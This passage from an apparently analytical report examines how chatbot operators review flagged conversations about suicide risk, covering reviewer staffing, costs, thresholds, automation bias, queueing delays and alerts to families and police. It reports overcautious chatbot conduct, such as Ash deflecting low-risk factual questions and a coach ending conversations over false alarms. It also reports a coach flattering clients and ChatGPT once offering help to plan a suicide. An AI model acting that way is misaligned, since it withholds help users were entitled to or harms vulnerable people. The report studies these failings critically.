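Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and 0.15% of them contain the risk. The example detector produces about 9,900 flags, which take about 1,650 hours to read at ten minutes each. A reviewer who reads for six hours a day gets through 36, so the operator needs about 275 reviewers on duty every day. If each reviewer works five days a week, the operator has to employ about 385, before allowing for holidays and illness. Reading harmless conversations would take up the equivalent of about 233 of the 275 reviewers on duty.

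A rarer risk needs nearly as many reviewers. At a base rate of 0.01%, there are a fifteenth as many real cases, but the operator still needs about 236 reviewers. The reading time per real case rises from just over an hour to about 14 hours.

Small errors in the measured specificity change these numbers a lot. Stamatis and colleagues report a specificity of 99.16%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.1% to 99.7%. The operator would need about 125 reviewers if the true figure were 99.7%, and about 570 if it were 98.1%. The operator would do well to run the detector silently for a few days and count the flags before hiring anyone.

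A count of flags would not reveal poor sensitivity. If the detector caught only 54% of real cases, the lower end of the confidence interval for its sensitivity, the operator would need about 255 reviewers instead of 275. The workload would look almost normal, but the detector would miss about 690 people a day.

A small service would have far fewer flags to review. With the same detector and a base rate of 1%, Grow Therapy's roughly 1,160 conversations a day would produce about 21 flags, which one clinician could read in three and a half hours.

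The largest companies could probably find 275 people. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts and rate the chatbot's replies, though their job is to improve ChatGPT's answers.

### What a cascade costs

When a cascade of two models passes its remaining flags to a person, the total cost is

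C = N(c1 + f1·c2 + f2·c3)

where c1, c2 and c3 are the costs of one check by the first model, the second model and a person, and f1 and f2 are the shares of all conversations that reach the second model and the person. Both shares are fractions of the original total, so f2 is not the share of the second model's conversations that go on to review.

Developers charge for use of their models by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the model at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic recommends this small model for high-volume work such as classification. *Claude Haiku 5.5 vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) puts its price at a twentieth of that of the larger Sonnet 5.5, which would make Sonnet's prices $2 and $10.

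The other inputs are assumptions. A conversation and the instructions for judging it total 3,000 tokens, each model writes 200 tokens of reasoning and verdict, and the first model passes 5% of conversations to the next. The cascade as a whole is as accurate as the example detector, so 0.99% of conversations reach a person. A reviewer costs $30 an hour including overheads, or $5 for a ten-minute review.

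| Step | Share of conversations | Cost of one check | Cost per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 100% | $0.0004 | $400 |
| Larger model | 5% | $0.008 | $400 |
| Person | 0.99% | $5 | about $49,400 |

Reviewers' wages account for about 98% of the $50,200 total, and would still account for more than 90% at $6 an hour. The price of the small model also makes little difference. The previous Haiku cost ten times as much per token, though it divided the same text into fewer tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*). With that model, the first step would have cost about $3,200. A live monitor that reread the conversation after each of 20 messages would raise the first step's cost to at most $8,000 at current prices.

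An operator that wants to save money should therefore try to send fewer harmless conversations to human reviewers. Dropping the small model and using the larger one to check every conversation would raise model costs from $800 to $8,000, but this would pay for itself if it removed 1,440 flags, about 15% of the total. It would also catch any cases that the small model would have missed. At these prices, the main reason to put a small model first is speed.

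OpenAI seems to have made a similar saving with images. Its November 2026 announcement, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, introduced a new tool for detecting abuse images. In the company's own evaluation on ChatGPT uploads, the tool cut the number of images people had to review by 48% while finding nearly as many abuse images (AiSeek, *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%*, 2026). The share of reviewed images that contained abuse roughly doubled, because reviewers saw nearly as many abuse images among about half as many images. A similar improvement in the example above would save about $23,700 per million conversations and raise the share of flags that are real from 15% to 29%. But conversations about suicide may be harder to sort than images.

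### What a false alarm does to the user

A false alarm takes up staff time, and the user may also notice it. Bentley and colleagues tested a scoring guide for chatbots' responses to suicide risk. Under the guide, failing to recognise signs of risk has "high potential for harm", while seeing risk where there is none, or continuing to ask unnecessary safety questions, is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm.

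That seems right for a single unneeded question or banner, but some false alarms have worse consequences. Grow Therapy's coach ended conversations with people who had panic-like symptoms and may well have wanted help then. When a flag goes to human review, a stranger reads a private conversation, and in the staffing example this happens to more than 8,000 people a day who were never at risk. If the reviewer also wrongly sees a risk, a parent or the police may be told.

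Caution can also make a service less useful to people who want to talk or learn about suicide but are not in danger. Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to Ash and several general models. Three GPT-5 models always gave direct answers to the questions that clinicians had rated very low risk, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. If someone asks how many Americans die by suicide each year, Ash might respond by asking what prompted the question. The researchers accept that this could reflect indiscriminate avoidance, although it could also be a sensible policy for a mental health service. Ash's indirect responses come from its training rather than a classifier's threshold, but an overly sensitive threshold can affect users in much the same way.

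False alarms could even lead to missed cases. A person who gets a crisis message after an ordinary remark about being tired may say less later, when they are in real danger. How often this happens is unknown, and an operator would struggle to find out from its own logs because they don't show what users held back.

### Choosing a threshold

If a missed case costs L and a false alarm costs F, an operator should flag a conversation when the expected cost of ignoring it is greater than the expected cost of flagging it. For a conversation with probability q of being risky, that means q × L > (1 − q) × F, or

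q > F / (F + L)

If a missed case is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a real case. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 0.1%. A sensible cut-off can therefore produce a high proportion of false alarms.

However, a classifier's score is usually not the probability used in the formula. The woman in the invented conversation wrote a message that scored 0.78. Suppose the classifier was trained on equal numbers of risky and harmless examples, and its scores were accurate probabilities for that mix. A score of 0.78 would then mean a probability of about 3.5% on a service where only 1% of cases are risky, and about 0.5% where the base rate is 0.15%. An operator can check what its scores mean by having people label conversations from across the score range, including below the threshold.

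Comparing a few possible thresholds may be easier in practice. The table does this for an invented detector run on a million conversations, of which 0.15% (1,500) contain what it is meant to detect.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 99.8% | 1,050 | 450 | 1,997 |
| Middle | 90% | 99.2% | 1,350 | 150 | 7,988 |
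| Low | 98% | 97.0% | 1,470 | 30 | 29,955 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 300 more people and adds 5,991 false alarms, about 20 for each extra person. Lowering it again to the low threshold catches another 120 people, with about 183 added false alarms for each. The high threshold is therefore best if a missed case is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the middle one if it is 100 times as bad, and the low one if it is 1,000 times as bad.

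No study establishes the right ratio. The scoring guide that Bentley and colleagues used supports treating a missed case as worse than a false alarm, but doesn't specify how much worse. The table still gives clinicians and managers concrete figures to discuss. At $5 a review, each extra person caught by the low threshold costs about $920 in staff time. Many operators would accept that cost if review gave them a good chance of preventing a suicide. To justify the low threshold, they would also have to believe that fewer than one in 183 of the additional false alarms does as much harm as a missed case.

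The harm from a missed case also depends on what else protects the user. Ash's chatbot usually gives crisis resources even when the classifier misses a case, so a miss probably does less harm there than in a service with no second defence. Catching a case also helps less if a clinician reads the flag the next morning than if someone can respond at once.

A threshold can be too high as well as too low. In 2025 OpenAI found that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. The company adjusted its thresholds in response, which helps with content that scores just below the line. But if a coded message scores 0.05, a threshold low enough to catch it would probably also flag a large share of ordinary conversations, so the operator needs a better detector.

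### When there are too few reviewers

In the comparison so far, someone reads every flag. Suppose instead that the operator has 100 reviewers, who together can read 3,600 conversations a day and who take flags in the order they arrive.

With the high threshold, the detector raises about 3,050 flags a day. The reviewers read all of them and find 1,050 people at risk. With the middle threshold, they read 39% of the flags and find about 520. With the low threshold, they read 11% and find about 170. Reviewers find the fewest people with the most sensitive setting because they spend their day on false alarms while real cases wait.

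Reading the highest scores first solves most of this problem. If at least 3,600 conversations are flagged, the reviewers see the same 3,600 whichever of the three thresholds the operator chooses, and find at least 1,050 people. But the official threshold no longer determines who gets a review. The operator may report a sensitivity of 98%, although its staff read little more than the high threshold would have flagged. The real cut-off also moves with demand, so a message that would have reached a reviewer one day may go unread on a busy night.

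When reviewers are fully occupied, a false alarm also takes ten minutes away from another conversation that might be real. This is a reason to raise the threshold for review, as Slingshot AI did in its audit of Ash when false alarms exceeded what its clinicians could review, or to hire more reviewers. In the example, going from 100 reviewers to about 260 would let the operator read every flag at the middle threshold and find 300 more people a day than at the high one.

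A shortage of reviewers shouldn't limit help that needs no reviewer, so an operator can set a separate threshold for each response. It might show a crisis banner at the low threshold, send conversations to a person at the middle one, and pause the chat only at the high one. In the example, about 31,400 people a day would see the banner, and fewer than 5% of them would be at risk. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much an unneeded banner bothers people. An operator could test this by showing the banner to a random half of the users who score between the low and middle thresholds. The trial would withhold the banner from some people who need it, so the chatbot itself would have to offer them help.

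## What human reviewers do and where they fail

The threshold determines which conversations a person reviews. What happens next depends on the reviewer's job, which affects what they know about the user and what they are authorized to do.

### Three kinds of reviewer

Companies that run general chatbots employ trust-and-safety staff to enforce their usage rules. A mental health service may employ clinicians to check its chatbot's conversations. At Grow Therapy, the user's own therapist can also read them.

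| Reviewer | What they see | What they can judge | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-and-safety staff | The flagged conversation and relevant past activity on the account | Whether the user broke the rules or may harm someone | To dismiss the flag, close the account or escalate the case |
| The operator's clinicians | Conversations from many users | Whether a user is at risk and whether the chatbot responded well | To escalate a case or ask for a change to the system |
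| The user's own therapist | Their own clients' conversations, and what they know from treatment | What a remark means coming from this client | To contact the client, change the treatment or switch off the chatbot |

Trust-and-safety staff would probably find that the woman who wrote "I'm just tired of being here" had broken no rule, and closing her account would not help her. A clinician at the company would recognise the warning signs but might know nothing about her beyond what she told the app. Her therapist may know whether she often talks like this, and can phone her.

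But a therapist sees too few conversations to notice that a chatbot keeps making the same mistake, and only someone who reads across many clients is likely to see the pattern. According to Scult and colleagues, more than half of the clinicians in Grow Therapy's network have at least one client who uses the coach. That is over 12,500 therapists, so the company's 350,000 conversations over ten months average fewer than 30 per therapist.

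The contractors whom Cox describes fill none of these roles, since they are not there to look after users.

### How OpenAI reviews a flagged conversation

OpenAI described its review process in an April 2026 post on community safety. A trained reviewer first reads the flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it does this because software may detect a worrying signal without identifying the user's intent. Reviewers work in secure systems, have limited access to user information and are bound by confidentiality.

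The reviewer can then dismiss a case that looks harmless or low-risk, or give it a lower priority. If an offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke the user's access immediately, and it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Users can appeal. If the reviewer cannot settle a case, it goes to more detailed human review.

OpenAI reserves its deepest investigation for a small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm. Investigators assess the overall risk against structured criteria, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. The company uses this investigation to decide whether to call the police.

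Written criteria should help different reviewers reach the same verdict. In Szoke's ASTRA study, a clinician and a research assistant labelled conversations using the same written definitions of the eight behaviours. On the first ten conversations, their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Over all 100 conversations, a third person had to settle 49 of the 800 labels, or about one for every two conversations. These conversations were invented, and real ones may well cause more disagreement.

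OpenAI also wants its criteria for police referrals to be flexible, because people rarely spell out a plan. Flexibility helps with unusual cases but leaves more room for reviewers to disagree. In the April post, OpenAI describes the order of the steps but does not give the criteria, the number of cases at each stage, the waiting times or how often reviewers disagree, so outsiders do not know how well the steps work.

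The process also suits users planning an attack better than suicidal users, because its main outcomes are a ban and a call to the police, and a suicidal user has usually done nothing wrong. According to the post, reviewers help decide whether to notify a teenager's parents, and a similar option for adults was planned. Otherwise, help for users at risk of self-harm comes from ChatGPT itself, which gives them crisis resources.

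Reviewers also miss problems that nobody has asked them to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when ChatGPT offered to help some users talk to spirits or plan a suicide. OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material at the time, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

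### What Grow Therapy's clinicians found

Grow Therapy's reviewers are licensed psychologists and clinical social workers, and much of their work is checking the system as a whole. An LLM judge scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness, and the clinicians then read a selection. They prioritize conversations that the live safety system flagged, and they sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily than others. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations for comparison.

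Scult and colleagues report that clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations the judge had flagged as in those it had not. Reviewers would therefore find about four times as many problems per hour by reading flagged conversations, if both kinds take equally long to read.

This ratio does not tell us how many problems the clinicians found, or what share of the total. The confirmation rates could be 40% and 10%, or 4% and 1%. The share depends on how much the judge flags. If it flags a fraction f of all conversations, and problems are four times as common among those, then the flagged group contains this share of all the problems:

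4f / (4f + (1 − f)) = 4f / (1 + 3f)

If the judge flags 5% of conversations, the flagged group contains 17% of the problems. At 10% it contains 31%, and at 20%, half. Scult and colleagues write that flagging captures "a substantial proportion" of quality concerns, but they do not give f. Grow Therapy's clinicians would have to read about 230 conversations a day to see half the problems.

The paper also omits how many conversations clinicians read, how large the random sample was and how many problems the clinicians confirmed. Its exact percentages for quality come from the automated evaluation. According to that evaluation, clients' language became more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, and clients seemed more motivated or ready to act by the end of 64.9%. These figures are based on what clients typed and may not reflect how they felt the next day. Three of the five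 authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it and one is working with it on research, so nobody independent has reported on the programme.

When the judge had given a conversation a low score, clinicians were less likely to see a problem in it if the live safety system had also intervened. Scult and colleagues think that in many of these cases the intervention had already moved the conversation to something more suitable for the client. Another possible explanation is that the judge gives some conversations low scores simply because an interruption makes them look unhelpful, in which case the safety system's interventions would be causing false alarms.

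The clinicians' best-documented contribution is a pair of corrections to the system. The first dealt with the false alarms over panic-like symptoms, which the clinicians blamed on the safety system's thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that after the company adjusted the thresholds, needless interruptions fell and detection of real danger did not get worse, but they give no figures. The claim about detection is hard to establish because real crises are rare. Even if the new setting caught all of 50 known crises, it could still miss up to about 6% of crises in general.

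The second correction addressed the coach's tendency to side with clients. The company had found that the more of a client's account the coach was given, the more it adopted the client's version of events and emotional tone. After the company shortened the history available to the model, the coach's score for avoiding flattery improved.

Shortening the history could remove context needed to recognise risk. Ash recognised one user's private code for self-harm only because the earlier explanation was still available. Grow Therapy's separate safety model receives its own context about the client, which should reduce this danger, but Scult and colleagues do not report testing for it.

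Neither fault would have been obvious from one conversation, because sending one panicking client to a crisis line looks cautious and one sympathetic reply about a difficult friend looks kind. Clinicians could see that something was wrong because they read many such conversations, and the company let them change the system.

### Should a clinician read everything?

Scult and colleagues argue that full review not only costs too much but may also make a service less safe, because people are bad at watching for rare events. They cite *Researches on the Measurement of Human Performance* (1950), by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. Within about half an hour, they began to miss more of them. As a chatbot improves, its failures become rarer,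 so reading its output becomes more like Mackworth's task.

The comparison is imperfect because a double jump is over in a moment, while a bad reply stays on the screen and the reviewer can reread it. Reading conversations is also more interesting than watching a pointer. Scult and colleagues did not measure how many failures their clinicians missed after an hour of reading. An operator could measure this by adding conversations with known faults to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

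Even inattentive clinicians might find more problems by reading every conversation than by reading a selection. If Grow Therapy's judge flagged 10% of conversations, clinicians who read only those and made no mistakes would find 31% of the problems. Reading everything and missing half the problems would still find 50%, but would take ten times as many hours. The strongest reasons against full review are therefore its cost and, if a clinician must approve each reply in advance, the delay. Users can tolerate a delay more easily in some services, such as those where a physician approves medical advice, than in a late-night conversation about distress.

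Reading every conversation is practical and worthwhile in a small trial. The best-known example is the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, which Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, about half of whom used the chatbot. Clinicians supervised all of its responses, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review that calls this the most rigorous human oversight among the chatbots it covers. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses such as medical advice.

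The 13 corrections are a stronger reason for full review. A classifier for suicidal intent is not designed to flag a chatbot that gives medical advice, and developers cannot build detectors for mistakes they have not yet discovered. Reading every conversation also shows which ones the automated checks miss, so an operator can measure the checks' sensitivity before relying on them. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that a study team has to be ready to step in, possibly right away.

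Monitoring the trial also required sustained attention. About 101 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, or some 26,000 in all. Heinz and colleagues report 28 staff interventions, about one for every 940 messages. At half a minute for each message and its reply, reading them all would take about 220 hours, or nearly eight hours per intervention. The 28 interventions include only the cases that staff noticed, and they may have missed others.

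Staff at a large service would find it difficult to provide such close attention, even with perfect detectors. If 100,000 similar people used Therabot and needed help at the same rate, staff would have to intervene about 14,000 times over safety concerns. Everyone in the trial had a mental health condition or a high risk of one, so a service for the general public should need fewer interventions per user.

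Researchers also call much looser arrangements "supervised". In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, staff checked conversations for alarming remarks by the chatbot two or three times a week, so a harmful reply could go unnoticed for days. That delay may be acceptable for help with smoking but would be far too long for suicidal thoughts. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required contacting the participant. But the researchers had excluded people with acute problems, so the pilot shows that staff can review alerts promptly but provides little evidence of how they would handle an emergency.

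Small pilots can also end without testing their safeguards. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could monitor the chatbot, and the software was meant to alert them to harmful content, but it sent no alerts. This could mean the chatbot was safe, the detector failed, or too few people used the chatbot for anything to go wrong.

Full review therefore suits the period when an operator knows least about its chatbot, including the weeks after a major change of model. The Dartmouth team still wants clinicians to oversee such products after trials end. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Heinz and Jacobson, the trial's senior author, have argued for this before legislators and regulators. Their trial supports having clinicians available to act, but it did not compare full review with the selective review that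 Grow Therapy uses.

### When reviewers trust the software too much

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations know the automated check's result before they make their own judgment, and they may accept that result even when the conversation contradicts it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures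 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, since the AI was fictitious and made many mistakes. But other research suggests a similar effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses less accurate than without any advice. Juniors and non-specialists are more likely to agree with a wrong answer, and people defer more when an answer is hard to check. Showing people the software's reasons does not reliably help, and sometimes makes them trust a wrong recommendation more.

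A flag for suicidal intent is very difficult to check because the reviewer has only the text and cannot ask the user what they meant, so reviewers may be especially prone to defer to the flag. An LLM judge can also write a fluent explanation for its verdict, as Grow Therapy's does in the company's published examples. If reviewers read that explanation before making their own assessment, it may account for some of their agreement with the judge. Scult and colleagues do not say whether their clinicians could see the scores. If the clinicians could, the true difference between flagged and unflagged conversations may be less than fourfold.

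Doctors do not always defer to AI in practice. In the randomised trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some physicians received assessments from a chatbot before seeing patients. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing their clinical notes from those of physicians who had no such help. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

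This is reassuring about ordinary consultations, but those physicians had the patient in front of them and could ask questions. The comparison also covered consultations as a whole, whereas the radiology experiment isolated the cases where the AI was wrong. A chatbot reviewer is in a position more like that of the radiologists, who worked from an image and a suggestion and had nobody to ask.

An operator can reduce the bias by hiding the score and explanation until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. The clinicians in the Ash audit worked this way. The operator can also mix unmarked, unflagged conversations into the queue, so reviewers cannot assume the software found something in everything they read. Both measures slow the work, so for urgent flags an operator might reasonably show the suspicious message immediately and reserve blind review for a sample.

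### Noticing a risk and understanding it

One small study suggests that a language model can be better than clinicians at noticing a risk but worse at finding out what it means. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, interviewed simulated patients by text, as if at a first psychiatric appointment. Each patient had a hidden safety concern, such as a high risk of self-harm, and was designed to disclose thoughts of self-harm only when asked carefully and directly.

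| | Clinicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 6 | 10 |
| Identified the safety concern | 3 (50%) | 9 (90%) |
| Also obtained the important details | 2 of those 3 (67%) | 3 of those 9 (33%) |

In six of its ten interviews, GPT-4o changed the subject after the patient disclosed something, without acknowledging it. One patient said they sometimes got tired of everything but were not going to do anything. The model's next question was about concentration. A clinician who received a similar answer from the same simulated patient followed up for six turns, asking about pleasure, hopelessness and, finally, whether the patient had the means to act.

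The sample is too small to show whether the clinicians or the model did better. If they were equally good at noticing, chance would produce a gap this large about 12% of the time. If one more clinician had failed to obtain the details, the rate would have been one in three for both groups. Counting all interviews, clinicians identified the concern and obtained the details in 2 of 6, and the model in 3 of 10. The clinicians also had only about 20 minutes, while intake interviews at Johns Hopkins, where Shi and colleagues work, routinely take more than an hour.

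Shi and colleagues tested interviewing, whereas a reviewer reads a finished conversation. But the transcripts show how a chatbot can leave a reviewer without the information they need. If the user partly discloses a suicidal thought and the chatbot asks about concentration, the clinician who opens the case the next morning has only that partial disclosure to work from, however skilled they are. An operator that wants good human decisions therefore needs a chatbot that follows up on warning signs, or reviewers who can contact the user and ask.

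### Workload and distress

OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. A Pulitzer Center article describes a tiny group that cannot keep up, which suggests that the team is too small. According to the article's headline, the group reads the darkest chats too late to help.

The staffing example in the previous section suggests how distressing such a job could be. Each reviewer reads 36 flagged conversations a day, of which five or six are from people really at risk of suicide. Over 220 working days, that is about 1,200 such conversations a year.

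A better detector would not reduce the number of distressing conversations reviewers must read. If it halved the number of flags by removing only false alarms, the operator would need about 137 reviewers, and each would read about 11 conversations a day from people at risk, without the harmless ones that used to come in between. The operator could use some of the savings to shorten shifts, which might also help reviewers stay attentive.

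The example's ten minutes per conversation is also too short for some of the most worrying cases. OpenAI wants reviewers to consider the surrounding conversation, which may be very long. A conversation of 200 messages averaging 100 words each has 20,000 words and takes about 80 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. A reviewer with a full queue will be tempted to skim it or rely on a summary written by software. If the summary leaves out the remark that mattered, the reviewer may miss it too.

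## Alerting therapists, relatives and police

A reviewer who decides that a risk is real often cannot help the user directly, so the operator has to decide whom to tell. The woman who wrote "I'm just tired of being here" had a therapist the company could contact. Most ChatGPT users have no clinician connected to their account, but OpenAI can alert a teenager's parent, an adult the user chose in advance or, if someone else is in danger, the police.

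### Who gets an alert

| Recipient | What prompts the alert | Who checks it first | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating therapist (Grow Therapy) | Active suicidal thoughts or apparent danger | Nobody; the software sends it | The therapist can read the conversation |
| Parent of a linked teenager (ChatGPT) | A serious self-harm concern, possible disordered eating, or an account closed over violence | Trained reviewers for the first two; the process for closures may differ | The type of concern, without a transcript |
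| Trusted Contact (ChatGPT) | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious concern | Trained reviewers, every time | That suicide came up in a worrying way, without a transcript |
| Police (ChatGPT) | An imminent and credible risk to others | Trained reviewers, then investigators | At least some of what the user wrote |

Grow Therapy can send its alerts automatically because they go to a therapist who already knows the client and has a duty of confidentiality. A false alarm may take up a few minutes of the therapist's time and lead to an awkward phone call for the client. But an alert sent at 11 p.m. may go unread until morning.

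Parents get less information and less certainty. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may not identify every concern. They may take up to a few hours to start working after a family links its accounts. A teenager can stop the alerts at any time by unlinking the accounts, but ChatGPT tells the parent when this happens. Alerts about accounts closed over violence began in July 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. OpenAI was working on a similar alert for accounts that it pauses because a teenager repeatedly discusses violence.

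In May, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an opt-in scheme in which an adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, and the contact receives a short message only if the reviewers also find a serious concern. OpenAI aims to review each case in under an hour. That target doesn't include the time the software takes to detect the concern or the time the contact takes to see the message.

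The advance warning is sensible. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human review under this scheme only after the user has received the warning. Some users will presumably call their friend themselves, which may be better than having a company do it. But the warning also gives users time to remove the contact, which the settings allow at any time. The scheme's greater weakness is that it protects only people who set it up before a crisis and have someone to name, which the most isolated users may not.

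### Why self-harm and threats have different rules

OpenAI's rule on threats to others has become firmer. In August 2025, the company said only that it might refer such threats to the police. By April 2026, it said it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

OpenAI said earlier that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. Its April post does not repeat that statement, but it mentions police referrals only for harm to others. In the most serious cases of self-harm, ChatGPT advises the user to seek emergency help.

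OpenAI does not usually refer suicidal users to the police, but it does not guarantee that it never will. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) said the company was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. The Trusted Contact help page also says that OpenAI may share information related to that feature with authorities when necessary to protect someone's safety.

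A threat against a neighbour can be treated differently from a user's risk of suicide because the neighbour has not accepted the risk, probably does not know about it and is not in the chat. The operator can offer a suicidal user help in the chat without telling anyone else. Police officers may also be the wrong people to send to someone who is frightened and has committed no crime. Privacy alone does not explain the difference, since a message threatening a neighbour is just as private as one about suicide.

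In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The therapist in that case had told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and then let him go. Nobody warned the woman he later killed. Calling the police may not protect the person in danger, so a chatbot operator that knows who the target is should at least ask whether someone has warned them.

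Therapists can break confidentiality to prevent a suicide, but they usually know the patient's name and history and can choose whom to call. OpenAI often has only an account and a conversation, so it has reason to be more cautious than a therapist about sending the police.

### How a queue delays an alert

Human review takes time even when each case is short, because cases arrive in bunches. If a reviewer can finish μ cases an hour and λ arrive each hour, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

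W = 1/(μ − λ)

The average number of cases waiting or under review is λ/(μ − λ). By Little's law, this number also equals the arrival rate, λ, multiplied by the average time each case spends in the system, W. Dividing by λ gives the formula W = 1/(μ − λ).

Suppose a reviewer can handle six cases an hour, so that the review itself takes ten minutes on average.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to finish a case | Cases that take more than an hour |
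|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 37% |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 61% |

Adding the last half case an hour doubles the delay because it halves the spare capacity that the reviewer uses to clear a backlog. The reviewer's 10 idle minutes in every hour keep the average wait down to an hour, though a manager may see them as room for more work.

The last column shows that with five arrivals an hour, the operator meets a one-hour target on average but misses it in more than a third of cases. To finish 95% of cases within an hour, the operator has to leave the reviewer idle half the time.

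The formula assumes one reviewer who works continuously, takes cases in order and has no limit on the length of the queue. It also assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the average time at five arrivals an hour would fall from 60 minutes to 35.

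Large teams do much better than the formula suggests because their members can share a queue. Two reviewers who share ten cases an hour finish each case about 33 minutes after it arrives, on average, and ten reviewers who share 50 take about 13 minutes. All of them are exactly as busy as the single reviewer who takes an hour. A company of OpenAI's size should therefore be able to meet a one-hour target most of the time without much idle staff, if it hires enough reviewers.

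The formula fails when cases arrive faster than reviewers can finish them. If eight cases arrive each hour for three hours, a single reviewer who finishes six an hour ends up six cases behind, and the queue keeps growing until arrivals slow down. It also fails when nobody is on duty. If reviewers leave at 11 p.m. and return at 8 a.m., a case that arrives at 11 p.m. waits nine hours, however quickly they work during the day.

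### Automatic and reviewed alerts

Automatic alerts avoid the review queue but pass on every false alarm. In the earlier staffing example, about 15% of flags were real at a base rate of 0.15%, so 1,000 automatic alerts to families would include 150 real cases and 850 false alarms. If reviewers checked those flags first, confirming 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirming 4% of the false ones, they would send 169 alerts, of which 135, or 80%, would be correct.

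Those reviewers would also dismiss 15 people who were at risk, and the families of the other 135 would hear later than they could have. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who receives the alert. A therapist can handle a false alert fairly easily. A parent who gets a text saying their child may be suicidal could panic or get angry, and a child who never said anything of the kind may stop trusting both the parent and the chatbot.

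When OpenAI introduced parental alerts, it nonetheless said that it was better to act and let a parent step in than to stay silent, even though it might sometimes be wrong. That is an argument for reviewers to confirm doubtful cases, but it doesn't require the company to skip review.

An operator can also combine automatic alerts with human review. Trusted Contact warns the user automatically, but a person reviews the message to someone else before it is sent. The user immediately gets a prompt to seek help, and a review backlog delays only the message to the other person, where a mistake would embarrass or expose the user. A mistaken police referral could do so much more harm that automatic alerts to police are hard to defend.

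### Two tests of parental alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested alerts in October 2026 and received none on newly linked accounts. Alerts arrived only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, so the Institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history rather than the severity of what a teenager says.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. OpenAI's help page says that alerts can take a few hours to start working, so a tester who began right after linking two accounts could have started before alerts were working.

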